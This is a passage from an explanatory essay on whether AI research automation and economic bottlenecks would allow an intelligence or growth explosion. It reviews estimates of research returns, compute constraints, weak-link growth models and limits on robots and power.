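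Drexler's account would be doubtful if one general system consistently outperformed collections of specialised ones. So far the evidence is mixed. General language models have replaced many separate programs for translating, summarising and classifying text, which one would not have expected from his account. But companies usually run such a model as many separate copies with limited jobs, and they often have one copy check another's work, which is close to what he described.

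More recent work treats intelligence as a social product. In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (2026), James Evans, Benjamin Bratton and Blaise Agüera y Arcas argue that earlier leaps in intelligence came from new ways of thinking together, such as language and institutions, and that the next will come from societies of people and AI agents. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), by Nenad Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind, describes a "patchwork" route to artificial general intelligence, in which agents with different skills trade work until the group can do things that no single agent can.

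The mechanism in both cases is specialisation and exchange, which also explains much of the wealth of human economies. A group of agents should therefore do better than a single agent with the same computing budget. Yubin Kim and colleagues tested this in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), using 180 combinations of models, tasks and ways of organising the agents. On financial analysis, which agents can divide among themselves, a team with a coordinator did 81% better than a single agent. On a planning task in which each step depended on the one before, every kind of team did 39 to 70% worse than a single agent.

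Coordination therefore takes effort, as it does among people, and adding agents does not reliably make a group smarter. Better models may coordinate with less effort. For a network to produce runaway progress, its advantage over a single system would have to keep growing as it improved, and its members would have to use that advantage to find still better ways of working together. An experiment on small teams of 2025 models cannot show whether that would happen.

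A society of agents could also exist entirely inside one company. The superhuman coder in Kokotajlo and Lifland's forecast, for example, is a workforce of thousands of copies. The laboratory-first view would gain support if such a workforce improved AI fastest while the company kept its discoveries secret, and the network view would gain support if progress were fastest where agents from many firms shared what they had learned.

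## Does research get harder faster than AI can add researchers?

The evidence is too weak to say. Most estimates for AI software suggest that AI could add researchers slightly faster than research gets harder, which would make progress accelerate. But these estimates come from years when computing power was growing quickly. If the software improvements depended on that growth, most of the estimates would be too low for progress to accelerate.

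### The return to research

Economists usually describe research with an equation that Charles Jones proposed in 1995:

growth rate of A = θ × I^λ × A^(−β)

Here, A is the level of technology, I is research effort and θ is a constant. For AI software, A could be how much work a program gets out of a given chip. The exponent λ describes how well research divides among people. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, they make progress only about 1.4 times as fast, because some of them duplicate each other's work. The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, the same team's percentage rate of progress halves each time technology doubles.

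The return to research, r, is λ divided by β. It is roughly the number of times technology doubles when cumulative research effort, meaning all the research done so far, doubles. If r is 2, doubling that total makes the technology four times as good. If r is 0.5, the technology becomes only about 1.4 times as good. (Ord's equation uses the same letter for a different quantity, an elasticity, which also has its threshold at 1.)

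Suppose AI does all the research on its own software and the number of chips is fixed. When the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so I rises in proportion to A. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ − β). It rises as technology advances if λ > β, which is the same as r > 1.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, illustrates this with an example. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and the first two papers double the software's efficiency, so the same chips can then run two AI researchers. Whether progress then speeds up or slows down depends on how many papers each further doubling takes.

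| Papers needed for each doubling | r | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three times as many as the last | 0.63 | 2 months | 3 months | 4.5 months |
| Twice as many | 1 | 2 months | 2 months | 2 months |
| 1.5 times as many | 1.7 | 2 months | 1.5 months | 1.1 months |

Research gets harder in all three rows. In the bottom row the number of researchers grows faster than the difficulty, and efficiency would become infinite after eight months if nothing else intervened.

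Progress can still be fast when r is below 1. If the first doubling took a month and r were 0.7, each doubling would take about 35% longer than the last, but software would still improve about 30-fold in the first ten months. An r above 1 cannot last forever, and Forethought expects r to fall to zero as software approaches the physical limits of what a fixed set of chips can do.

### Chips and the whole economy

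*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb, contains the best-known measurements of research productivity, which is the growth rate of a technology divided by the number of researchers working on it. They estimated the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wages of skilled workers. Research productivity fell in nearly every field they examined. Keeping up Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, took 18 times as many researchers by 2014 as in the early 1970s.

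Research productivity can fall a long way even when r is high. Transistor density grew by about 35% a year and research effort by about 7% a year, so r was about 35/7, or 5. At that value, about 15% more cumulative research doubles transistor density.

Assuming λ is 1, Bloom and his co-authors estimated β at 3.1 for the whole US economy, which makes r about 0.32. Cumulative research would have to rise more than eightfold to double productivity. These two values match the large weight on hardware research and the small weight on general research in the four-sector model of Davidson and colleagues, where extra output can also pay for more machines.

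The figure of 0.32 is less reliable than it looks. In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) reanalysed the same data for 1948 to 2014 and obtained a similar value, about 0.25, but found no statistically significant evidence that research effort affected productivity. Research effort and productivity rose so steadily together that 66 years of data provided only about as much information for separating λ from β as three independent observations would. The estimate of r is reasonable if one already believes that research drove productivity, but the data give little support for that belief.

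### Estimates for software

The best data on software come from Stockfish, a free chess program. Its developers test proposed changes by having versions of the program play each other, so the number of tests a day measures research effort. For 2013 to 2024, Erdil and colleagues compared this number with the fall in the computing power Stockfish needed to play at a given strength. They estimated r at 0.83, but the data are also consistent with values slightly above 1.

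Simply dividing one growth rate by the other would have given an r of 2.4. This shortcut works when research effort and technology have both grown at steady rates for a long time, but otherwise it can be wrong by a factor of three. Many other estimates of r rely on it.

The same study covers four other kinds of software, with much less data. For each, it combines a single average rate of improvement with the number of people who published papers on the subject. Its highest estimate, 3.5, is for programs that work out whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once. The rate of improvement for these programs comes from a sentence in another paper's abstract saying that better algorithms had helped at least as much as better hardware. Erdil and colleagues combined this with Moore's law to get a doubling every two years.

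Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, applied the paper-counting method to language models, which matter more here than chess. Their estimate is 1.89, and the whole range is above 1. They caution that counting papers on language misses ideas borrowed from other fields, such as residual connections, a technique from computer vision. They also had to assume that software improved at a constant rate.

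Their second method uses OpenAI's growth from 2022 to 2025. The company's spending on computing grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while the efficiency of training language models improved about threefold. If computing accounts for two-thirds of research input, r is just under 1. This method leaves out research done elsewhere, which probably grew more slowly than OpenAI. If so, the true r is higher.

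Forethought puts r at about 1 to 4. Eth and Davidson adjust estimates like those of Erdil and colleagues upwards, because the figures mostly leave out improvements made after a model's main training and abilities that earlier models lacked entirely. They think including each of these could as much as double r. They then reduce their range to 0.5 to 2 to allow for a fixed number of chips. These adjustments are judgements, and are large enough to decide the answer.

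All these estimates treat making AI more capable as equivalent to adding more AIs. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that by the same logic, enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than one of the field's leading researchers. Tadepalli's model divides AI research into tasks, some of which AI cannot yet do. In this model, runaway progress occurs only if AI becomes cheaper to run quickly enough and the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks quickly enough. Rapid progress on one cannot make up for slow progress on the other.

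The second condition looks easier to meet. According to the evaluation organisation METR, the length of software tasks that AI can complete with a 50% success rate has doubled about every four months since 2023. Tadepalli calculates from this that the return for capability is 3.45, well above the required 1. The return for efficiency is only 1.07, because each year AI has become about 2.5 times cheaper to run while staff at leading laboratories has grown about 2.4-fold. In the model, slowing the efficiency gains by about 6% would prevent an explosion.

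Tadepalli ran the model 200,000 times with different plausible inputs, and 49% of the runs produced runaway progress. According to the study, this figure shouldn't be treated as a probability because the inputs are so uncertain. Estimates of efficiency progress from the study's four sources range from about 9% a year to more than threefold a year.

| Software | Source | r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
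| Chess | Erdil and colleagues | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Linear programming, a method of planning and scheduling | Erdil and colleagues | 1.1 | 0.2–3.1 |
| Computer vision | Erdil and colleagues | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
| Computer vision | Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and error | Erdil and colleagues | 1.6 | 0.5–3.7 |
| Logic solvers | Erdil and colleagues | 3.5 | 1.3–6.9 |
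| Language models | Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| AI software in general | Forethought | – | 1–4, or 0.5–2 with fixed chips |
| Cost of running AI | Tadepalli | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but this is weaker support than it appears because several rows share data or methods. An error in counting research effort would affect many of them.

### Easy gains come first

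Some of the largest past improvements came from fairly simple discoveries that can't be made again. Tadepalli gives the examples of removing duplicated text from training data and correcting the balance between a model's size and the amount of data it learns from.

Estimates of r already account for research getting harder, because they measure how much harder it became as people used up the easy gains. The objection adds to these estimates only if the difficulty is about to rise faster than it did in the past.

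Research could get harder faster than AI can add researchers if the remaining problems are beyond the AI's ability. In a model proposed in 2026, Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty compare research to picking apples, with each AI able to reach only up to a certain height. They assume that AI labour is abundant, so a large workforce would strip the lower branches quickly. Progress would then depend on how much higher the next AI could reach, because adding pickers of the same height would not help.

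The length of the tasks AI can do has been growing quickly, and Tadepalli's figure of 3.45 measures this growth. But the figure is based on the assumption that AI research tasks vary in length in the same way as the 96 tasks in METR's tests. If the research that matters most takes people months and cannot be split into shorter pieces, AI might not be able to do it until much later than the figure implies.

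### Dividing the work

Jones's equation sets no limit on the speed of progress. Doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion however many there already are, so an unlimited workforce could make unlimited progress in five minutes. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, considers this implausible. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over.

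AI research has similar limits. Some calculations in a training run need the results of earlier ones, so more chips allow more runs at once without making each run shorter. Researchers also have to learn from each other's results and avoid repeating each other's work. Tools can help with both problems once someone has invented them.

Trammell therefore adds the number of researchers who can usefully work at once to the usual two quantities. If this limit rises as fast as the number of AI researchers, r above 1 still produces an explosion. If it rises somewhat more slowly, the explosion takes longer, and if it rises more slowly still, automation might increase the growth rate once without making it climb indefinitely. An r above 1 would therefore no longer guarantee an explosion, though an r below 1 would still rule out one from more researchers alone.

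AI researchers should be easier to coordinate than people. A new copy starts with all the knowledge the others have, and copies can share code and experimental records without months of training. Trammell expects this to produce a large one-time jump in how many researchers can work together, and still thinks automating research will probably lead to a technological explosion. But copies of one model currently tend to share blind spots, so a thousand of them may explore fewer ideas than a thousand people would.

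Nobody has measured how quickly this limit rises. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger teams of AI agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and recording the team size at which extra agents mostly duplicate work. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how much that size changes.

### Chips for experiments

Extra AI researchers may also have to wait for chips to run experiments, as Erdil and Barnett argued. Davidson (2025), in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, discusses one standard formula for combining thinking and experiments. It implies that even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress only about 30-fold. Progress would then stop accelerating, but only after reaching a pace of about 30 years' progress a year.

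Ho and Whitfill consider a milder case, in which extra thinking always helps but computing power accounts for two-thirds of research input. If computing power is fixed, only the other third can grow, so r falls to a third of its previous value. The estimate for language models falls from 1.89 to 0.63. r would have to start above 3 to stay above 1, and nearly all the central estimates in the table are lower than that.

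How easily thinking can replace experiments is therefore crucial, and Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure it. They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, when computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If computing and researchers can easily replace each other, companies should have shifted strongly towards computing. Otherwise, they would have had to keep the two more nearly in proportion.

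The answer depends on the elasticity of substitution between computing and labour, which measures how much companies change their mix of the two when the relative price changes by 1%. If it is above 1, labour can replace computing well enough for a software-only explosion to be possible. If it is below 1, a shortage of computing eventually holds research back, unless ideas get easier to find as technology advances, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

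The first calculation, which counts raw computing power, gives 2.58. The second, which counts experiments nearly as large as the latest AI models, gives −0.10. These experiments have become more expensive because AI models have grown faster than computing has become cheaper. A negative value is impossible in the calculation's model, but −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero, so it implies that thinking cannot replace experiments at all.

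The two results lead to opposite conclusions, and neither is based on strong data. The study has only 27 observations, one per company per year. It also assumes that every company always used a third as much computing for research as for training, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. In the second calculation, this implies that the number of large experiments never changed, even though that number is one of the two inputs being studied.

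Forethought replies that better software reduces the computing power experiments need. If researchers could train a model like GPT-3 on a laptop, anyone with a laptop could run experiments of that size. AI researchers could also design experiments better, find mistakes before running them, and stop a run once its result was clear.

Reducing the computing power an experiment needs helps less if the experiments that matter always have to be about as large as the best current model. Better software lets developers get more out of both an experiment and the finished model, so the number of full-size experiments they can run stays the same. The disagreement therefore depends largely on whether small experiments predict the results of large ones. They sometimes do, as when OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power.

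Long training runs are a related obstacle. Forethought suggests that developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. After a 30-fold gain, for example, they could train a model in a third of the time and still have a tenfold gain left to improve it. Rounds of improvement would then keep getting shorter, as Ord's argument requires for runaway growth, but each model would improve by less than it could have.

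### Gains that appear only at large scale

Past software progress may also have depended on growing computing power in a less obvious way. An earlier estimate held that better algorithms made training language models 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. To examine it, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small models with and without the main innovations of that period and measured how much computing power each innovation saved. Together, the innovations they tested reduced the computing power needed by less than a factor of ten.

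Most of the difference comes from improvements that save more computing power as models get larger. The most important was the switch from LSTMs, an older type of neural network, to transformers, which nearly all language models now use. In small experiments, transformers needed about an eighth as much computing power as LSTMs to reach a modest standard, and a twenty-ninth as much to reach a higher one. The early transformer's advantage grows to about 350-fold when extrapolated to the computing power that notable models typically used in 2023, which was far less than the largest models used. A better balance between model size and training data multiplies the saving by another 3.7.

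These two changes account for 88% of the gains that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale. Much of the apparently steady progress in software may therefore have come from the same two discoveries, which yielded larger gains each year as laboratories bought more chips. With a fixed number of chips, those gains would stop growing. Anyone estimating r from the old record would credit researchers with gains that came from hardware.

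Finding such improvements may also take a lot of computing power. Josephson, in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, reports that the algorithms that help most at large scale also need the most computing power to discover and confirm. A small test might make a method as important as the transformer look useless.

The main weakness of this evidence is how far it must be extrapolated. The largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters, the numbers a network learns, while GPT-3 had 175 billion in 2020. The study also stops in 2023, so it misses the later shift to models that reason at length before answering, and it leaves out most improvements made after the main training. Forethought says researchers can make progress in both areas without very large experiments.

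Dependence on scale does not rule out a large gain either. An explosion would begin with far more chips than anyone had in 2023, and there may be algorithms suited to that scale that people have not had time to find. We cannot tell from the historical record whether AI researchers could find many of them or only one or two.

Data could be another limit. Cunningham and colleagues treat it as a separate input to AI capabilities, alongside labour and computing power. Ho and Whitfill say they might think an explosion less likely if most past software progress turned out to come from better data, and they propose experiments to separate data's contribution from the rest.

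### Two sceptics

The philosopher David Thorstad argued in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that the case for a singularity rests on implausible assumptions about growth. He disputes the philosopher David Chalmers's 2010 argument that a more intelligent system would be proportionately better at designing intelligent systems. Thorstad replies that good ideas become harder to find, that a single bottleneck can stop progress even when everything else is improving, and that physical limits eventually slow any kind of growth. He also notes that huge increases in computing power have often produced only modest gains on tasks such as chess.

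Chalmers in effect assumes that r is at least 1 and stays at least 1 while AI improves enormously. Thorstad is right that this needs evidence, but one of his main examples, Moore's law, supports the other side at least as well. The research effort behind it rose 18-fold, while the number of transistors on a chip rose about three-million-fold. If better chips had increased the number of researchers in proportion, the workforce would have grown far faster than the difficulty. Rising difficulty alone is therefore not enough to conclude that progress would slow.

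Ramez Naam, a technologist and science-fiction writer, argued in 2014 that self-improvement would slow if the difficulty of designing a mind rose faster than the mind's intelligence, which here means an r below 1. His sceptical case of September 2026 relies on fitting a curve to past progress, and the curve's shape depends on the choice of axes.

Whether a chess program's progress appears to slow down, speed up or stay steady depends on what the graph plots. Doubling Stockfish's computing power adds about 100 points to its rating, according to the conversion that Erdil and colleagues use. A graph of rating against computing power flattens, because each further 100 points takes twice as much extra computing power as the last. If the program's efficiency doubles every year, a graph of its efficiency over time curves upwards, while a graph of its rating over the same years is a straight line.

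The right measure for runaway progress is how much research an AI can do. Estimates of r use efficiency instead, because a program that needs half as much computing power can run as twice as many copies. Efficiency is a poor measure if one excellent researcher is worth more than a thousand average ones, since a small rise in ability could then matter more than a large rise in the number of copies. It is also a poor measure if the extra copies spend most of their time waiting for experiments to finish.

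## Would tasks that AI cannot do hold back the rest of the economy?

Tasks that AI cannot do would hold back the rest of the economy if they are essential and extra AI work cannot make up for them. AI could then improve enormously at everything else while total output rose only modestly. But a task stops limiting output once machines can do it cheaply, so economists and AI optimists disagree mainly about how long some tasks will still need people.

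### How a weak link works

In 1986, cold weather stiffened a rubber seal called an O-ring on the space shuttle Challenger, and the failure of that one part destroyed the shuttle. The economist Michael Kremer named a theory of production after the O-ring. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) compares an economy to a car whose weaker parts limit its speed, even if other parts could stand 300 miles an hour.

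Suppose a delivery company has two tasks, office work (a) and driving (b), which count equally, and that its output is:

output = 1 / (0.5/a + 0.5/b)

Both tasks start at 1, so output is 1. If AI makes office work ten times as productive, output rises to 1.82. If it makes office work a hundred times as productive, output rises to 1.98. Even if office work becomes infinitely productive, output only doubles. After that, output grows only as fast as driving improves.

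The company could do better by retraining its office staff as drivers. If that doubled the amount of driving, output would be 4 instead of 2.

The formula assumes an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, so a 1% fall in one task's relative price leads the company to use only about 0.5% more of it relative to the other. (The 0.5s in the formula itself are the weights of the two tasks.) Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, give a general version. If some tasks now account for a share s of all spending and AI makes them unlimited, output is multiplied by:

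(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

Here, σ is the elasticity of substitution. The table applies this to three cases: software (about 2% of the US economy), all the work people do with their minds (about a third, by their estimate), and the delivery company's half.

| Elasticity of substitution | Unlimited software | Unlimited cognitive work | Unlimited supply of half of all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.9% more output | 19% | 35% |
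| 0.5 | 2% | 50% | 100% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% | 700% |
| 1 | no limit | no limit | no limit |

Jones often gives the example that infinite software would make the United States just 2% richer. That figure assumes an elasticity of 0.5. At 0.3, the value that Jones and Tonetti prefer, the gain is less than 1%.

These gains are small partly because the formula keeps the other tasks unchanged. For cognitive work, that means millions of office workers lose their tasks and take up no others. If they all moved into the remaining jobs, doubling the workforce there, and did the work equally well, the gain at an elasticity of 0.3 would be about 48% instead of 19%, which would still be a one-time gain and far from a singularity.

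The bottom half of the table shows how much the results depend on the elasticity. Jones and Tonetti chose 0.3 because a review of many studies found about that value for substitution between machines and workers. More recent estimates run from 0.4 to 0.7. They argue that even these are upper limits for substitution between tasks, because firms in the data could also give whole tasks to machines. Albrecht agrees in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* that most estimates are well below 1.

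### Computers everywhere, at a falling share of income

Jones points out that a desktop computer now has about 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, yet nobody is 100 million times as productive. A computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but somebody still has to decide which matrix to invert.

When a task becomes cheap but cannot replace other tasks, people spend less on it in total. In the delivery company, office work earns half of all income at first, but 9% after it becomes ten times as productive. Jones and Tonetti found a milder effect in US business, where the share of income going to computers rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the dot-com boom of the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%.

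Since 2007, the price of computing on graphics chips has fallen fifty-fold, and the chips' share of income has fallen by less than a third. With an elasticity below 1, the share should fall as the price does, but an elasticity of 0.3 and no new uses for computers would have cut it by over 90%. People must therefore have kept finding new tasks for the chips.

In *The singularity and the knife-edge* (2026), the economist John Quiggin asks whether demand for computation grows more or less than proportionately when its price falls. He thinks that for decades growth in demand has nearly offset the fall in price, leaving information technology with a roughly constant share of the economy. If superintelligent agents arrive, demand could grow so fast that AI takes over the economy. Otherwise, AI may transform fields such as coding and mathematics but have little effect on most others. People would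 still benefit, but the companies building data centres would lose most of their money. In late November 2026, Quiggin thought the second outcome slightly more plausible, but said nobody can be sure.

Customers' spending on AI helps pay for AI research, so a fall in that spending would also weaken one of the feedback loops in the argument for a singularity. AI could spread to every office and become so cheap that it no longer earned enough to fund its successor.

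Quiggin's essay includes a 2005 review of Kurzweil's book on the singularity. The American publisher's copy took six weeks to arrive, about as long as a book would have taken to reach Quiggin's great-grandfather by steamship. By 2005, anyone with an Internet connection could download shelves of books in minutes.

### What machines have done since 1950

Jones and Tonetti studied how much of past growth came from automation. In their model, every task is essential, and either people or machines do each one, whichever is cheaper. Productivity can rise because machines get better at their tasks, people get better at theirs, or other changes affect all tasks at once.

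Most of the numbers come from official statistics, but nobody had recorded when each task was automated. Jones and Tonetti therefore asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list 100 or more essential tasks for each industry. Each had to be a task that people could in principle do and that the industry needed both at the start of the period and today, such as attaching tyres in a car factory. The tool then estimated how much of each task machines did at roughly ten-year intervals.

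By this measure, machines of all kinds did about 33% of tasks in US private business in 1950, 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023. In a typical year, they took over about 1.7% of the tasks that people were still doing.

The calculation also assumes that firms automate their more labour-intensive tasks first. Jones and Tonetti justify this with Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks people find hard, such as complicated arithmetic, are often easy for machines, and vice versa.

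A firm gains nothing at the moment it hands a task to a machine, because it switches when the costs are equal. The gain comes later, as the machine improves relative to the worker. Suppose a machine and a clerk each cost £10 to process a batch of forms. If the machine gets 3.6% better each year relative to the clerk, after 20 years it can do the batch for about half of what the clerk would cost. Jones and Tonetti estimate that, in private business, machines improved at least 3.6% a year faster than people. In their estimates, the gains from automation account for all productivity growth, leaving none to be explained by people getting better at their tasks or by anything else.

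They then imagined that firms had stopped automating in 1950. Machines would have kept improving at their actual pace, but only at the third of tasks they already did. The economy would have lost 87% of its growth in total factor productivity between 1950 and 2023. The tasks machines did would have become so cheap that they made up almost none of total costs, so making them even cheaper would hardly have mattered.

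This is a strong argument that the range of tasks AI can do matters more than how well it does any one of them. Better technology raised growth for 70 years because it kept reaching new tasks, so an AI that became superhuman at coding and went no further would repeat the 1950 freeze. On this evidence, growth in the wider economy would accelerate lastingly only if AI spread into many kinds of work.

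The 87% figure is much less reliable than the argument. Jones and Tonetti call their use of ChatGPT a "heroic measurement" and plan to repeat it to see if the answers are consistent. When they halved the automation rate, the minimum advantage of machines over people fell from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1, so automation could account for as little as a few per cent of growth. An elasticity of 0.1 lowers the figure to 57%, and an elasticity of 0.5 raises it to 134%, meaning that productivity would have fallen without automation.

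The results also vary by industry. Farming would have lost 28% of its productivity growth if automation had stopped in 1950. If it had stopped in 1987, car makers would have lost 57% and computer makers 20%.

### Two simulations of the future

Jones and Tonetti then added research to the model. Research produces ideas, ideas improve machines, and better machines take over more tasks, including research tasks. They used the model to project the future under two assumptions about AI.

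In one simulation, AI continues the pattern of US business since 1950. Growth in income per person rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. In 2060, people are 13% richer than if growth had stayed constant.

In the other case, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and nears 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite around 2060, provided machines can eventually do everything. In newer simulations that Jones presented in May 2026, growth in this case reaches 13% by 2040.

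The fast simulation begins with growth of 4.2%, about twice the actual rate, so it assumes that growth has already sped up. If the speedup came ten years later, the explosion in growth presumably would too.

Whether growth runs away depends on a number much like the total elasticity in other growth models, which has to exceed 1. Jones and Tonetti approximate it from the model's starting values:

(0.5% + 1.43 × automation rate) / 3%

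The 0.5% is their guess at how fast people improve at their own tasks, and the 3% is total growth, including population growth. In the computer industry, machines took over about 4% of the remaining human tasks each year, which gives a total of about 2. For private business, the rate was 1.7%, which gives a total just under 1. By this approximation, a rate of 1.75% would reach the threshold.

That difference is tiny, and growth just above and just below the threshold would look alike for a long time. Below the threshold, growth in the slow simulation still climbs towards 19% a year, but over centuries. Jones and Tonetti also compared three assumptions about the last tasks: machines eventually do them all, 3% always stay with people, or the human share shrinks forever without reaching zero. In the slow simulation, the three paths are indistinguishable for 75 years. After that, growth explodes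 in the first case. In the second, it eventually falls to 0.5% a year, the rate at which people improve. Decades of modest growth would therefore not rule out a later explosion.

Jones expects AI to change the world between 2015 and 2045 much more than the Internet did between 1990 and 2020. In Jones's worst case, growth continues at the steady 2% of the past 150 years. Jones (2025), in *AI and Economic Growth*, described this view as a departure from a career spent studying that steady growth.

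*Past Automation and Future AI* (Balsinde, 2026), a summary of a seminar on the model, notes that a slow acceleration may give humanity time to deal with inequality and AI's dangers. But Jones warns that weak links could make those dangers arrive sooner. Improving an economy requires strengthening most of its links, while an attacker needs to break only one, for instance by using AI to hack the financial system.

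### How fast would automation have to be?

Davidson and colleagues found that growth can explode despite bottlenecks if AI takes over new tasks fast enough. The weak-link formula can be used to make a rough estimate of the speed required.

Suppose that machines do their tasks almost without limit and people move to the remaining tasks. When the number of remaining tasks halves, each one gets twice as many workers, and together they make up a smaller part of what the economy needs. Output then quadruples if the elasticity is 0.5 and rises about 2.7-fold if it is 0.3. The table uses 0.3 and ignores every other source of growth.

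| Remaining human tasks that machines take over each year | Time for human tasks to halve | Growth in output |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7%, as in US business since 1950 | 40 years | 2.5% a year |
| 4.2%, as in computer making since 1987 | 16 years | 6% a year |
| 17% | under 4 years | 30% a year |

Explosive growth, meaning 30% a year, would therefore require automation about ten times as fast as the historical rate. For the growth rate to keep rising, automation would have to keep accelerating until no tasks were left for people to do.

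Generative AI has not yet reached even the historical pace of automation. If it does about 3% of the economy's tasks four years after ChatGPT's release, it has taken over less than 1% a year on average. The current rate is probably higher, since AI did almost nothing at the start. Other machines are also taking over tasks.

A post on the investing and forecasting blog Bayesian Investor accepts most of Jones's reasoning but predicts faster growth, of at least 30% by 2040, because robots should match a typical person at general labour by about the end of this decade. Jones and Tonetti give examples of tasks that people will probably do for decades, such as calming a patient with dementia at night, rewiring an old building and running a kindergarten class. The post predicts that by about 2030 AI will outdo people at whichever of these tasks are needed for economic growth.

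The post's best evidence is how quickly AI has improved at cognitive tasks. METR, for example, finds that AI can complete longer and longer software tasks. Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, so they include little of this progress. But the post offers little evidence that the trend will extend to physical work, and self-driving cars are a precedent for slower progress there. As Jones points out, a robot car won a desert race run by the US defence research agency in 2005, and more than 20 years later people still do most of the driving.

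Radiology shows how a job can survive the automation of its best-known task. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists. There are more radiologists today, and they earn more, because they do many things besides reading scans. Jones argues that automating three-quarters of a job can raise its pay by making the remaining quarter scarcer, while automating all of it lowers pay.

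Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, thinks the model misses what is new about AI. In the model, every idea improves machines at all tasks in a fixed pattern, so researchers cannot concentrate on a bottleneck. In practice, scarcity makes a bottleneck expensive, so anyone who found a way around it would make a lot of money. A shortage of electricians, for example, would encourage firms to design wiring that a simple robot could install.

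The model also treats an idea for a better AI like any other idea, and assumes that research uses the same mix of tasks as the rest of the economy. It therefore cannot represent a laboratory where AI improves AI long before it can do other work, such as running a kindergarten. Coey also suggests counting AI workers separately from ordinary machines, and letting AI help people with the tasks they keep. Each change would probably speed up growth in the model. But Coey concedes that "it takes a model to beat a model" and has not built a version with these changes. Coey was also responding to an earlier draft.

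### Can old elasticities describe new machines?

Most of these results depend on elasticities that economists measured when machines needed people to operate them. Trammell and Patel's *Capital in the 22nd Century* gives the example of hammers, which lose value when there are too few people to use them. Full automation would change that, because machines could swing the hammers themselves. The measured elasticities would then underestimate how far machines could replace people.

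The same doubt applies to optimistic estimates. In 2025, Matthew Barnett estimated how much growth AI could bring by greatly increasing the supply of remote work. *Comment on Barnett (2025)* objects that the estimate relies on small past changes, while AI might multiply the remote workforce a thousandfold. Substituting remote work for in-person work may be easy at first and then become much harder.

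A hospital could easily move its billing, scheduling and some consultations online. A study of those changes would find that remote work replaces on-site work easily. But once everything that can move online has moved, even a million more remote workers would not help a patient who needs surgery. The comment adds that pandemic data are similarly misleading because employers did not choose at random which tasks went remote.

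Elasticities estimated from past data could therefore be too low if AI can eventually do everything, and too high if some work still needs humans. Evidence about the tasks that are hardest to automate, such as how quickly robots become able to do work they weren't designed for, would be more useful than further measurements of the old economy, which will not settle the question.

### Robots, power and land

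Some limits, such as the number of robots, have little to do with how clever AI is. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 4.7 million industrial robots worldwide at the end of 2024, roughly one for every 800 workers, and most of them repeat a few fixed movements. According to *The Industrial Explosion*, an essay on how AI could transform physical production, the last doubling in the number of robots took six years. At that rate, going from 4.7 million robots to 500 million would take about 40 years.

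A laboratory can run millions of copies of a new AI as soon as it has trained one. But Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* points out that even if someone built a perfect humanoid robot, making millions of them would still take years. The essay predicts that AI would first direct human workers, raising output before there were enough robots to replace them.

The essay tentatively estimates that robots that could build more robots might double in number in about a year, even with current physical technology. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* also estimates about a year for doubling the whole physical economy if labour were no constraint. It uses the US government's input-output tables, which record what every industry buys from every other, to calculate how much steel, machinery and power a second copy of the country's factories would require. It then calculates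 how long the existing factories would need to produce it all. According to Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth*, an interview about this method, the result holds even under heavy regulation, and scarce raw materials are not a hard barrier.

These estimates are a good reason to think that steel and copper would not stop an economy from growing very fast. But they assume full automation from the start, so they provide little evidence on whether tasks that still need humans will hold back growth before automation is complete.

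Electricity is a more immediate problem. The International Energy Agency estimated that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's electricity, and in 2025 it expected this to more than double by 2030. New power plants need a connection to the grid, and a typical American plant completed in 2023 started operating nearly five years after its connection request, compared with less than two years in 2008, according to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. Companies can avoid some of the wait by generating power on site, but they still need turbines, fuel and permits.

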